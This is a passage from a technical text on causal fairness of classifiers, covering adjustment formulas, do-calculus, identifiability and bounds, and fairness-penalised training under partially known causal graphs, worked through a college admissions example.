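Pr(ŷ | do(V=v)) = Σ Pr(ŷ, v, pa) / Pr(v | pa), summing over pa.

The chain rule splits the numerator into Pr(ŷ | v, pa) · Pr(v | pa) · Pr(pa). The middle term cancels, leaving

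Pr(ŷ | do(V=v)) = Σ Pr(ŷ | v, pa) · Pr(pa).

This second formula adjusts for the parent variables. It averages the decision rates across groups of people with the same values of those variables, weighting each rate by the group's share of the whole population.

The first formula is inverse probability weighting, which counts each person with V=v as 1/Pr(v | pa) people. Of 1,000 applicants in the admissions example, 400 men and 100 women play chess. Men play with probability 0.8 and women with probability 0.2, so each male player counts as 1.25 people and each female player as 5. The weighted group has 500 men and 500 women, like the full pool of applicants. The classifier admits 248 of the male players and 70 of the female players, which become 310 and 350 after weighting. The interventional probability of admission is therefore 660/1,000, or 66%.

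Because those 100 women have a weight of 5, a chance error in their records counts five times, so the method is fragile where weights are large. If no women played chess, the weight would be undefined. Adjustment would fail too, because nobody could tell from the records which departments such women would choose, even if the classifier were known. The requirement that every group include some people with V=v is called overlap or positivity.

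#### Choosing what to adjust for

Any set of variables can replace the parents of V in the formula if it blocks every back-door path from V to the decision and contains nothing downstream of V. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into V. The parents of department are gender and hobby, but hobby alone blocks both D ← H → Ŷ and D ← G → H → Ŷ, so a college can compute the effect of department without recording gender.

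Adjusting for too many variables is also a mistake. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for a valid adjustment set when a single variable V is set and the graph has no hidden common causes. The set must block every path between V and the outcome except those directed from V to the outcome, and it must exclude the later variables on those directed paths and all their descendants. If the college adjusted for department as well as gender when it set hobby, it would get a gap of 40 points instead of the correct 32, because holding department fixed removes the 8 points that chess players lose by choosing computer science more often.

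### The trap in setting two variables

Setting both gender and department creates a problem that doesn't arise when we set only one of them. Hobby affects both the choice of department and the decision, so we have to adjust for it. But setting gender also changes how many people have the hobby.

Pearl and Robins (2013; first published in 1995) describe the same problem in medicine in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*. Doctors prescribe the drug bactrim to AIDS patients at two times. Some patients develop a form of pneumonia in between, and the second doctor consults that history before choosing a dose. The pneumonia reflects the patient's immune status, which affects survival, so an analysis that ignored it would confuse the effect of the second dose with the reasons for prescribing it. But the first dose helps to prevent pneumonia, so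 the analysis cannot treat pneumonia as fixed either. Pearl and Robins therefore weight each pneumonia history by its probability given the first dose.

For the admissions example, the corresponding formula is

Pr(ŷ | do(G=g), do(D=d)) = Σ Pr(ŷ | g, h, d) · Pr(h | g), summing over h.

The following table compares it with two mistaken choices of weights for computer science.

| Shares used to weight players and non-players | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Gap |
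|---|---|---|---|
| Among those of that gender who chose computer science, Pr(h \| g, D=1) | 0.551 | 0.422 | 0.129 |
| Among all applicants, Pr(h) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Among all applicants of that gender, Pr(h \| g) | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The overall shares in the middle row are correct when only department is set. When gender is also set, they give men and women the same mix of hobbies, which removes the influence that the college wants to measure.

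This mistake always favours the developer. The classifier does not read gender, so it makes the same decision for men and women with the same hobby and department. Averaging those decisions with the same weights for both genders gives a gap of zero. Any classifier that reads only hobby and department would pass, even one that admitted all chess players and nobody else.

No other choice of adjustment variables makes the simple formula valid, because leaving hobby out keeps D ← H → Ŷ open and including it blocks G → H → Ŷ. The gap is still identifiable, which illustrates Perković's general point that the existence of an adjustment set is sufficient for identification but not necessary.

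### The extended adjustment formula

Salimi and colleagues give a formula that handles any number of settings. List the variables to set as V₀, …, Vₘ, in an order where none is downstream of a later one, and let paᵢ be the values of Vᵢ's parents. Then

Pr(ŷ | do(V₀=v₀, …, Vₘ=vₘ)) = Σ Pr(ŷ | v₀, …, vₘ, pa₀, …, paₘ) · ∏ᵢ Pr(paᵢ | pa₀, v₀, …, paᵢ₋₁, vᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the values of all the parents. Each set of parents gets the probability it has given the *earlier* settings, so the formula avoids the trap.

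In the admissions example, gender comes first and department second. Gender has no parents, so its factor is 1. The parents of department are gender and hobby, and their factor is Pr(g, h | G=g), which equals Pr(h | g). With everyone in computer science, the formula gives 0.52 for men and 0.28 for women, a gap of 0.24, as expected. The formula is close to one that Pearl and Robins trace to Robins's 1986 work, though Salimi and colleagues believed it was new. Pearl and Robins's version allows any suitable variables in place of the parents, and choosing the parents gives the formula above.

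### The three rules of do-calculus

All these formulas require the relevant parents to be in the data. When some are missing, Pearl's do-calculus can show whether another formula exists. It consists of three rules for rewriting interventional probabilities. Pearl (2012) states them in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* for any disjoint sets of variables, here called Y, V, Z and W. Each rule holds if V and W together d-separate Y from Z after certain arrows are removed from the graph.

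| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop an observation | Pr(y \| do(v), z, w) = Pr(y \| do(v), w) | those into V |
| 2. Exchange setting for observing | Pr(y \| do(v), do(z), w) = Pr(y \| do(v), z, w) | those into V and out of Z |
| 3. Drop an intervention | Pr(y \| do(v), do(z), w) = Pr(y \| do(v), w) | those into V, then those into any member of Z that is not upstream of W |

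Rule 2 lets us replace "set gender" with "observe gender". To apply it to Pr(ŷ | do(g), do(d)), we delete the arrows into department and out of gender. This leaves gender with no connections, so it is d-separated from the decision, and the probability equals Pr(ŷ | g, do(d)).

Three more steps remove the other intervention:

1. The chain rule gives Σ Pr(ŷ | g, h, do(d)) · Pr(h | g, do(d)), summing over h.
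2. By rule 3, the second factor is Pr(h | g). Without the arrows into department, the only path between department and hobby runs through the collider at Ŷ.
3. By rule 2, the first factor is Pr(ŷ | g, h, d). Without the arrows out of department, gender and hobby block every path from department to the decision.

The result is the formula with the correct weights, Pr(h | g), which nobody had to choose by judgement.

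The rules are also complete, meaning that if the data and graph determine an interventional probability, some sequence of these rules and ordinary probability steps will give a formula for it. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved this separately in papers that first appeared in 2006. So if a complete search finds no formula, there are two models with the same graph and the same data but different values for that probability.

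This guarantee assumes that one dataset covers all the observed variables. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) extends it to certain combinations of ordinary records and experiments. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that it does not extend to arbitrary collections of partial records. In the paper's counterexample, each of three datasets covers only two of the four variables. Together they determine the joint distribution of two variables that never appear in the same dataset, but no sequence of the do-calculus rules derives it. So if a college keeps gender and hobbies in one file and departments in another, a failed derivation does not prove that the answer cannot be determined from its data.

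### When one variable is set and another observed

Computing the conditional interventional probability Pr(Ŷ | do(S=s), Z=z) takes a further step. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives an algorithm that first uses rule 2 to turn as many observed variables as possible into set ones. An observed variable qualifies if it has no open back-door path to the decision, given everything else observed and set. If some observed variables remain, the algorithm computes their joint probability with the decision under the intervention, then divides it by their own probability under the same intervention.

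For Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(G=1), D=1), rule 2 does not apply to department, because the back-door path D ← H → Ŷ is open. The joint probability is

Pr(Ŷ=1, D=1 | do(G=1)) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.452.

If everyone were a man, 82% would choose computer science, so the answer is 0.452/0.82 = 0.551. The same steps for women give 0.076/0.18 = 0.422. Observing hobby as well would block the back-door path, and observing the department would then be equivalent to setting it.

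Shpitser and Pearl prove that this algorithm finds every identifiable probability of this kind. They also show a case in which an earlier algorithm by Jin Tian returns a formula for a probability that is not identifiable.

Observing a variable can make identification easier or harder. Suppose family background affects both race and schooling but is missing from the data, and race also affects schooling. If a classifier reads only schooling, we cannot compute Pr(Ŷ | do(race)), because we cannot separate the effect of race on schooling from that of family background. We can easily compute Pr(Ŷ | do(race), schooling), because it is the classifier's rule, but it is useless as a test of fairness because it is the same for every race.

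Now suppose the classifier uses only a qualification that affects schooling but that race does not affect. Setting race then has no effect on the overall admission rate. But the rate among people with a given schooling depends on how race and qualification together determine who gets that schooling, and we cannot compute this because family background is missing.

### The same data with one arrow reversed

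All the figures so far depend on the arrow from gender to hobby. Reversing it would be odd, since taking up chess does not change anyone's gender, but the same data could describe variables for which the reversed arrow makes sense. Suppose S is religion and H is home region. The region where people grow up affects their religion, so the arrow becomes H → S. The data, the classifier and all the other arrows stay the same.

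Setting religion now deletes the arrow from region, so every religious group has the region mix of the whole population, half and half. For S=1, the calculation averages 62% and 30%, and for S=0 it averages 70% and 38%.

| Quantity | Arrow S → H (gender and hobby) | Arrow H → S (religion and region) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap in admission rates | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Gap when we set S | 0.112 | −0.08 |
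| Gap when we set S and department | 0.24 | 0 |

With the arrow reversed, the gap from setting S alone changes sign, and the gap from setting both S and department disappears. The overall shares Pr(h), which were the wrong weights before, are now correct, and the extended adjustment formula uses them because region is a parent of religion. If department is admissible, the classifier fails justifiable fairness in the first graph and satisfies it in the second.

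No amount of data on the four variables could determine which way this arrow points, as with the arrow between hobby and department. Religious groups may still have grounds for complaint even though the condition holds in the second graph. A college that favours one region also favours that region's majority religion, and the condition does not cover that advantage because religion did not cause it.

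Results in published analyses can shift just as much. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a tool that divides the observed gap between groups into causal and non-causal parts, and applies it to US census data on gender and income. One analysis treats education as a confounder, a source of non-causal association between gender and income, and working hours as an effect of gender. Women are then about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of these points. In another analysis, the confounders are native country and the person's relationship within the household, while hours and occupation are effects of gender. The total effect of gender is then only 0.53 points out of an observed gap of 17.36.

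The second result is hard to accept as evidence that gender matters little. The household variable distinguishes husbands from wives, so it depends on gender by definition, and adjusting for it removes part of what the analysis should measure. The adjustment also comes close to violating the overlap requirement, because the formula needs the income of women recorded as husbands.

### Hidden common causes

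So far, the data have included every common cause. Suppose instead that a protected attribute S affects a feature X, an unrecorded variable affects both, and the classifier outputs Ŷ = X. Half the people have S = 1. Of these, 80% have X = 1, compared with 20% of the others.

The gap under do(S=s) would be 0.6 without the hidden cause, but with it we know only part of each rate. Setting S=1 would not affect people who already have S=1, so their rate stays at 80%. The records do not show what would happen to the other half, whose rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

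| Setting | People who have S=1 | People who have S=0 | Rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has S=1 | 80% | unknown | between 0.4 and 0.9 |
| Everyone has S=0 | unknown | 20% | between 0.1 and 0.6 |

The gap is therefore between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and both extremes are possible. The gap would be 0.8, for instance, if everyone with S=0 would have X=1 if S were set to 1, and everyone with S=1 would have X=0 if S were set to 0.

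Neither collecting more of the college's records nor knowing the classifier exactly narrows these bounds. They always include zero, since the hidden cause might produce the entire association between S and X. Without a limit on hidden common causes of S and the features, no set of records can show that a classifier violates the condition on do(S=s).

Setting every input avoids the difficulty. Once we set X=x, the output is x whatever the hidden cause does, so the gap is zero. Hidden causes create uncertainty only when influence passes through personal characteristics that we have not fixed.

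#### When only the department is confounded

A more limited hidden cause allows the data to rule something out. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers the gap when someone sets both sex and department, in a model where this gap is not identifiable. For each department d, it lies between

Pr(Ŷ=1, D=d | S=1) + Pr(Ŷ=0, D=d | S=0) − 1

and

1 − Pr(Ŷ=0, D=d | S=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1, D=d | S=0).

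We know the admission rate of the men who applied to this department, but the men who applied elsewhere might all have been admitted or all rejected if they had applied to this department instead. This reasoning assumes that no hidden variable affects sex.

If the college in the admissions example had no records of hobbies, the gap for computer science would lie between −0.444 and 0.556. This interval contains the true value of 0.24, but it also contains zero. Suppose instead that 90% of men and 90% of women apply to the same department, which admits all the men and none of the women. The lower bound is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so setting department would leave a gap of at least 80 percentage points whatever the hidden cause. Fairness requires zero to lie between the bounds, which gives a set of inequalities. If the data violate any of them, fairness is refuted within this model. Satisfying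 them all does not prove fairness, because a wide interval can contain large gaps as well as zero.

#### Bounds for counterfactual fairness

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, extend the idea to counterfactual measures, which are harder to identify even with a known graph. They prove that when the recorded variables have finitely many values, hidden variables with finitely many values can reproduce both the data and the measure. For example, with four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, each hidden variable needs at most 17 values. A program repeatedly draws hidden distributions and equations that fit the data, calculates the measure for each draw, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

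The method was applied to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The table shows the intervals for three parts of the difference in high-risk scores between groups, including the spurious part, which arises from common causes.

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Age | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
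| Sex | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

Three of the intervals include both positive and negative values, so the analysis does not determine even the direction of those effects. The narrow interval for race is less informative than it looks, because the graph that Rho and colleagues use has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed difference of 0.254. Anyone who thinks that race influences defendants' criminal records would need a different graph and would get different intervals.

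A 95% interval of this kind also gives a weaker guarantee than the bounds of −0.2 and 0.8 derived above. Many models fit the data equally well, and the program's starting assumptions determine how often it draws each one, so a model whose value lies outside the interval may fit the data perfectly. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest values drawn to approximate the worst case.

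### In what sense the conditions are testable

Salimi and colleagues call interventional fairness "testable from the data", but Kilbertus and colleagues write that their condition "cannot in general be inferred by an observational method", because it depends on the causal graph. These statements seem to conflict, since both conditions compare interventional probabilities.

Both can be right, because identifiability depends on the assumptions. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy them and give the same data also give the same value for the quantity. Salimi and colleagues assume that the graph is known and that the data contain every variable in it. This makes the gap of 0.24 identifiable, but usually not counterfactual fairness, which also depends on the equations and the noise. Kilbertus and colleagues do not take the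 graph as given, and the religion example confirms their claim, since the same data give a gap of 0.24 under one graph and 0 under another.

Salimi and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for justifiable fairness that doesn't require knowing the graph. Suppose that the data include every variable and that all combinations of values occur. Then a classifier is justifiably fair if its decision is independent of all other variables given the admissible ones. The department-only classifier passes this test if department is admissible. A classifier that fails the test may still be justifiably fair. The original classifier fails because its decisions also depend on H, but it is justifiably fair if H is home region and region affects religion.

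"Testable from the data" is therefore too strong as a general description of the conditions, and "testable from the data given the graph" would be accurate. In the admissions example, the data cannot show which graph is correct. Gender, hobby and department all have arrows between them, so the graph implies no independence among the three that records could contradict. Its only testable implication is that gender and the decision are independent given hobby and department, which is true because the program reads nothing else. The direction of the arrow between gender and hobby, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.24 and 0, has to come from outside the data.

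## When the graph is only partly known

A college's records may not show which way every arrow points, but the college can use them to rule out many graphs, and use common sense to rule out more. Sometimes all the remaining graphs give the same interventional probability. When they don't, the college can still train a classifier that keeps the gap small across them.

### What the records can settle

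Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. One cannot use observational data to tell graphs in the same class apart without strong assumptions about the equations, for example that they are linear with a particular kind of noise. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider i → m ← j with no arrow between i and j.

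Suppose a college has records of gender (G), hobby (H) and department (D), and that faithfulness holds. How much of the causal graph it can learn depends on which independences it finds.

- If gender and hobby are independent but each is related to department, the only possible graph is G → D ← H.
- If gender and department are related but become independent once hobby is known, three graphs fit: G → H → D, G ← H ← D and G ← H → D.
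- If there are no independences at all, as in the admissions example, every pair has an arrow and no v-structure is possible. Each variable then points to all the later ones in some ordering, and all six orderings fit the records equally well.

A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) summarises a class of graphs in one picture. It has an arrow where the edge points the same way in every graph in the class, and a plain line where the direction varies. In the admissions example, the CPDAG for gender, hobby and department is a triangle of three plain lines.

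Background knowledge can turn some lines into arrows, and each new arrow may determine the direction of other lines. In the case with three graphs, if we learn that gender affects hobby, we can infer that hobby affects department, because D → H would create a v-structure that the records rule out. Other lines can be directed because the opposite direction would create a cycle. When no more lines can be directed by these rules, the result is an MPDAG (maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph). In the admissions example, we know that neither hobby nor department affects gender, so the MPDAG has the arrows G → H and G → D and a plain line between H and D.

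### Six orderings and their gaps

The table shows how much the admission rate for men exceeds the rate for women under each ordering, using the same classifier and records throughout.

| Ordering, causes first | Gap when we set gender and department | Gap when we set gender only |
|---|---|---|
| G, H, D | 0.24 | 0.112 |
| G, D, H | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| D, G, H | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| H, G, D | 0 | −0.08 |
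| H, D, G | 0 | 0 |
| D, H, G | 0 | 0 |

The gap in the second column is 0.4 times the difference between the shares of men and women who play chess. Under G, H, D, the graph used so far, that difference is 0.6, so the gap is 0.24. If hobby comes last, it also depends on department, so the shares are those among the people who chose computer science. These are 87.8% for men and 55.6% for women, which gives a gap of 0.129. If hobby comes before gender, setting gender cannot change hobby, so there is no gap.

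If we know that gender has no causes here, two orderings remain: G, H, D, which gives a gap of 0.24, and G, D, H, which gives a gap of 0.129. If we also know that applicants took up their hobbies before they chose a department, only the first ordering remains, and the gap is 0.24.

### When the missing arrows do not matter

The last column of the table is 0.112 for both orderings that start with gender, so a college that sets only gender doesn't need to know how hobby and department are related.

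Zuo and colleagues derive the general rule from a theorem of Perković's. Let T be the set of variables we intervene on. The interventional distribution of Ŷ is identifiable from an MPDAG exactly when no undirected edge joins a variable in T to a variable outside T. Undirected edges within T, or among the variables outside it, don't affect identifiability.

The formula treats variables connected by plain lines as a single block, called a bucket. Write b₁, …, bₖ for the values of the buckets outside T, and pa(bᵢ) for the values of the variables with arrows into bucket i. Then

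Pr(ŷ | do(T=t)) = Σ Pr(ŷ | v) · ∏ᵢ Pr(bᵢ | pa(bᵢ)),

where v stands for the values of all the variables except Ŷ, and the sum runs over the variables outside T. This is the truncated factorisation with buckets in place of single variables. When we set only gender, hobby and department form one bucket, and the formula becomes

Pr(ŷ | do(G=g)) = Σ Pr(ŷ | g, h, d) · Pr(h, d | g).

The factor Pr(h, d | g) is the same whichever way the arrow between hobby and department points.

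When we set department too, the line between H and D joins a variable we set to one we don't. Hobby responds to the department we choose in one of the remaining graphs but not in the other, so the formula no longer applies. If the college labels department admissible, it therefore has to know whether department affects hobby, which it could otherwise ignore.

The word "exactly" depends on the augmented graph, in which every variable has an arrow into Ŷ. A particular classifier may ignore the variable in question. For example, the department-only classifier has no gap when we set gender and department, whatever the relation between hobby and department. So if a plain line is in the wrong place, we cannot determine the gap from the graph for every classifier, but we may still be able to for the one in use.

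### Averaging the graphs or taking the worst

When the distribution is not identifiable, Zuo and colleagues list every valid way to direct the undirected edges that prevent identification, compute the unfairness under each, and average the results. In the admissions example, the unfairness is 0.24 under one choice of directions and 0.129 under the other, so the average is 0.1845. The other option is to take the worst case, 0.24.

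If the true graph is on the list, the true gap is no larger than the worst-case gap. An average gap of 0.05 over ten graphs, by contrast, could include a gap of 0.5 in the true one. But limiting the worst-case gap can make the classifier much less accurate because of one far-fetched graph. Averaging limits the influence of any single graph.

The average's weights mean very little because they don't reflect how plausible anyone finds the graphs. Without the knowledge about gender, the mean gap over the six orderings is 0.083. Zuo and colleagues' procedure directs only the lines between variables we set and variables we don't, which gives four partly directed graphs and an average of 0.092.

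The two options can also lead to different classifiers. Suppose the classifier may read gender and gives women a bonus in computer science (setting aside whether the law allows this). A bonus of 24 points closes the gap under G, H, D but puts men 11.1 points behind under G, D, H. A bonus of 12.9 points closes the gap under G, D, H but leaves women 11.1 points behind under G, H, D. The average size of the gap is about 5.5 points for both bonuses and every bonus in between, so they all have the same average penalty. The worst-case penalty is lowest at 18.45 points, which leaves a gap of about 5.5 points in each graph. That seems the better choice for a college that doesn't know which graph is true.

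### Penalised training on simulated interventions

Three recent methods train a classifier using a partly known graph. All three penalize unfairness during training rather than repairing the training data. They differ mainly in how they estimate unfairness.

A simpler approach is to use only features that are definitely not downstream of the protected attribute. Zuo and colleagues treat this as a baseline because it guarantees fairness but can discard most of the useful information. In the admissions example, it would discard everything, since hobby and department are both downstream of gender. Their own method, ε-IFair, keeps all the features.

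1. Learn a CPDAG of the features and the protected attribute from the records, and add background knowledge to get an MPDAG.
2. Arrange the buckets in causal order, and estimate from the records how each one depends on its parents.
3. Simulate people under each intervention, for example one group with everyone's gender set to man and another with everyone's set to woman, drawing the remaining buckets in order.
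4. Train a neural network on the real records to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the distance between its predictions for the simulated groups.

A larger λ gives more weight to fairness. The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two predictions are, typically k(u, w) = exp(−(u − w)²/σ), where σ sets the scale. The squared MMD is

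average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups.

If the groups have the same distribution of predictions, the predictions are on average as similar across groups as within them, and the MMD is zero. MMD also detects differences that don't show up in the averages. In the earlier example, where two names have equal average scores but different distributions, the squared MMD with σ = 1 is about 0.13.

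These values are squared MMDs, not percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions, they are proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap divides them by four. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.24 gives 0.073.

#### How well it worked

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with 5 to 30 variables, using 10 graphs of each size and 1,000 records per graph. Models without a penalty had the lowest error and the most unfairness. Models that used only definite non-descendants had close to zero unfairness but considerably higher error. ε-IFair covered the range in between, and for some values of λ it came close to the better baseline on each measure.

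The main tests started from the correct CPDAG, plus whatever background knowledge made the effect identifiable, so they show how the method performs when step 1 goes well. In another test, a standard algorithm learned the CPDAG from the data, and the results followed a similar pattern. A further test used four graphs where the effect was not identifiable, with between two and nine ways to direct the lines. Averaging over these ways did not necessarily make predictions worse at the same level of unfairness.

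The tests on real data were more limited. One predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. In the learned graph, sex affected only going out, study time, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. The test set contained 19 women and 20 men, and Zuo and colleagues caution that the measured unfairness may not be very accurate. The other test predicted loan defaults and compared borrowers aged 23 and 30. Every feature was possibly or definitely downstream of age, so the baseline that uses only definite non-descendants could not run.

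### Listing the possible parents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, penalise the worst case instead. Adjusting for the parents of S is enough to find the effect of setting S alone, so graphs in which S has the same parents give the same answer. Their method therefore does not have to go through every graph in the class.

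1. Learn a CPDAG and add background knowledge, as before.
2. List the possible sets of parents of S. Each contains the definite parents and some of the variables that a plain line joins to S. A set is possible if pointing those lines into S, and the remaining lines out of S, creates no new v-structure and no cycle of three arrows.
3. For each set, estimate the effect of S on the predictions by weighting the records.
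4. Train the model to minimise its error plus λ times the worst violation over all the sets, where a violation is the amount by which the estimated effect exceeds a tolerance C. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in turn, because the effects change with the model.

In the admissions example without background knowledge, gender has four possible parent sets. The gap is 0.112 with no parents, −0.08 with hobby, 0.129 with department and 0 with both. These four calculations replace six and give every value in the last column of the earlier table. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. If ten features all had plain lines to S and to one another, there would be almost 40 million orderings but only 1,024 parent sets.

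#### What keeping the descendants can achieve

Li and colleagues use a small example to show why keeping features downstream of S can help. Let S affect two features, X₁ = S + U₁ and X₂ = S + U₂, and let the outcome be Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + U_Y. The difference X₁ − X₂ equals U₁ − U₂, which does not depend on S. It still helps predict Y unless the variance of U₂ is exactly twice that of U₁. A model that uses this difference can therefore be fair and informative, even though a rule against using descendants of S would leave it with no features.

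But this works only because we know the graph. The records fit X₁ → S → X₂ and X₂ → S → X₁ equally well. In the first, setting S changes X₂ but not X₁, so X₁ − X₂ changes too. Consider a linear model αX₁ + βX₂ + γS. The effect of S is zero in all three graphs only if α + β + γ = 0, β + γ = 0 and α + γ = 0. The only solution is α = β = γ = 0, which gives a model that predicts the same value for everyone. Worst-case training with zero tolerance would therefore discard all the information that the example was meant to save. If we know that S has no causes, only α + β + γ = 0 remains, and X₁ − X₂ satisfies it.

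#### Results and how often the list was right

In the results below, error is the root mean squared error, and unfairness is the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two settings of S. The random graphs had 10 variables. Adult is a set of US census records on income, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Model | Error, random graphs | Unfairness, random graphs | Error, Adult | Unfairness, Adult |
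|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.433 | 0.506 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.747 | 0.128 | 0.611 | 0.187 |
| ε-IFair | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.413 | 0.155 |
| Local method | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.171 |

The local method did better than ε-IFair on the random graphs, but the difference of 0.018 in unfairness is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.175 and 0.187. On Adult, ε-IFair was fairer and the local method more accurate. Oddly, both had a lower error than the model with no penalty. A penalty can help a model generalise, but an improvement this large suggests that the models also differed in some other way.

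The worst-case guarantee depends on the list containing the right parent sets, and Li and colleagues measured how often it did. Without background knowledge, 44% of the listed sets were correct, and the list contained only 27% of the sets it should have had. When they supplied half of the true arrows, these figures rose to 74% and 40%. The penalty still reduced unfairness in their tests, but with lists this incomplete, the worst case is not a reliable upper limit on the true gap.

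### Graphs over clusters of variables

Errors like these are common because learning a graph requires many independence tests, and each can give a wrong result. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping the variables into clusters and learning only how the clusters are connected.

1. Divide the variables into clusters so that the arrows between clusters form no cycle.
2. Learn a CPDAG over the clusters with CLOC, an algorithm by Tara Anand and colleagues.
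3. List the possible parent clusters of S. Where these are not enough to block every back-door path, add other clusters. If that fails, split some of the clusters and learn the graph again.
4. For each resulting set, weight the records and calculate the MMD between predictions under different settings of S. Train the model to minimise its error plus λ times the largest of these values.

The rule in step 1 excludes some natural groupings. If a college put gender and department in one cluster and hobby in another, the arrow G → H would lead from the first cluster to the second and H → D would lead back, forming a cycle. Chikahara calls a division without cycles an "admissible partition", a term unrelated to admissible variables. In tests that deliberately broke the rule, the method lost much of its advantage. On the smallest graphs, its unfairness was 0.072, compared with 0.071 for a model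 that left out S.

Step 3 needs care because clusters do not behave like single variables. Suppose gender affects a strength test, education affects a written test, and both tests belong to the cluster "test results". If the two tests have no connection, observing both results does not make gender and education dependent, even though the cluster looks like a collider. The cluster graph therefore carries extra marks that record which dependences arise.

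Chikahara found a way to speed up step 4 when S has many values. If S combines gender and race, each with two values, there are four combinations and six pairs to compare. Comparing each combination with the mixture of all four instead gives the same total up to a constant factor, and the number of comparisons grows much more slowly as values are added.

The cluster method had its clearest advantage on large graphs. With 45 variables and linear equations, its unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 for ε-IFair and 0.052 for the local method. With 15 variables the methods were closer, at 0.060 for the cluster method and 0.069 for each of the other two. Errors in the graph accounted for most of the unfairness at 15 variables. When given the correct CPDAG for the same data, the cluster method reached 0.021, ε-IFair 0.012 and the local method 0.019.

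#### Adult and German credit

Chikahara also compared the methods on Adult, this time with both gender and race protected, and on the German credit data, with gender and age protected. The German data contain 1,000 people labeled as good or bad credit risks. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unfairness is measured using MMD.

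| Model | AUC, Adult | Unfairness, Adult | AUC, German | Unfairness, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| No definite descendants, by the learned graph | 0.815 | 0.026 | 0.726 | 0.085 |
| Non-descendants only, by the reference graph | 0.709 | 0.000 | 0.582 | 0.000 |
| ε-IFair | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.756 | 0.082 |
| Local method | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 |
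| Cluster method | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 |

On the German data, the cluster method removed more than 60% of the unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. On Adult, it removed about half, lost more accuracy, and left practically the same unfairness as the other two penalised methods. Dropping the definite descendants barely improved fairness on Adult, probably because that model keeps the possible descendants. With only non-descendants, the German model did little better than guessing.

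Nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, so Chikahara took a reference graph for each from earlier papers, used it to choose which variables to adjust for, and calculated the MMD from weighted records. The resulting unfairness scores are correct only if those graphs are. The zeros in the third row follow from the same assumption, because a model that uses only non-descendants in the reference graph must score zero when the same graph is used to evaluate it. The earlier analyses of US census data showed that a different choice of graph can reduce the estimated effect of gender on income from most of the observed gap to almost nothing.

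The other two papers scored unfairness differently. Zuo and colleagues split the real test records by sex or age, which is valid if these attributes share no causes with the features. Li and colleagues learned an MPDAG from the real data, picked one of its graphs at random, fitted linear equations to it and treated the result as the truth. Their figures for Adult therefore describe a simulated population based on the census records. The unfairness scores of the three papers are not comparable.

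### Adjustment when some variables are admissible

Most of these experiments set only the protected attribute. When they also set admissible variables, the methods that rely on weighting have the problem described earlier, where they must adjust for hobby even though gender affects it.

Chikahara gives two versions of the adjustment formula. The version in the main text averages over the distribution of the adjustment variables Z among people who actually have the chosen values of S and the admissible variables. This amounts to the observed comparison, which gives 0.129 in the admissions example. The derivation in the appendix uses the overall distribution Pr(z), and the weights in the penalty correspond to this version. With Z = {hobby}, these weights always gave a gap of zero. Under the ordering G, H, D, the true gap is 0.24, which neither version gives.

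The appendix version is correct when S does not influence Z, as in the example where home region affects religion. When S does influence Z, the penalty can be too small. For the two orderings that start with gender, the candidates would be Z = {hobby}, with a gap of 0, and an empty Z, with a gap of 0.129. The "worst case" would be the larger of these, 0.129, which is little more than half the gap that could exist. In a footnote, Li and colleagues suggest treating admissible variables as part of S, but adjusting for the parents of gender and department together also gives a gap of 0.

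In Chikahara's tests with admissible variables, the cluster method still did well. On linear data with 15 variables, its unfairness, computed from the true equations, was 0.058, compared with 0.099 for ε-IFair and 0.244 without a penalty. But the graphs were random and sparse, so the troublesome pattern, in which S affects a variable that affects an admissible one, was probably uncommon. A college that suspects this pattern should use the extended adjustment formula for each candidate graph.

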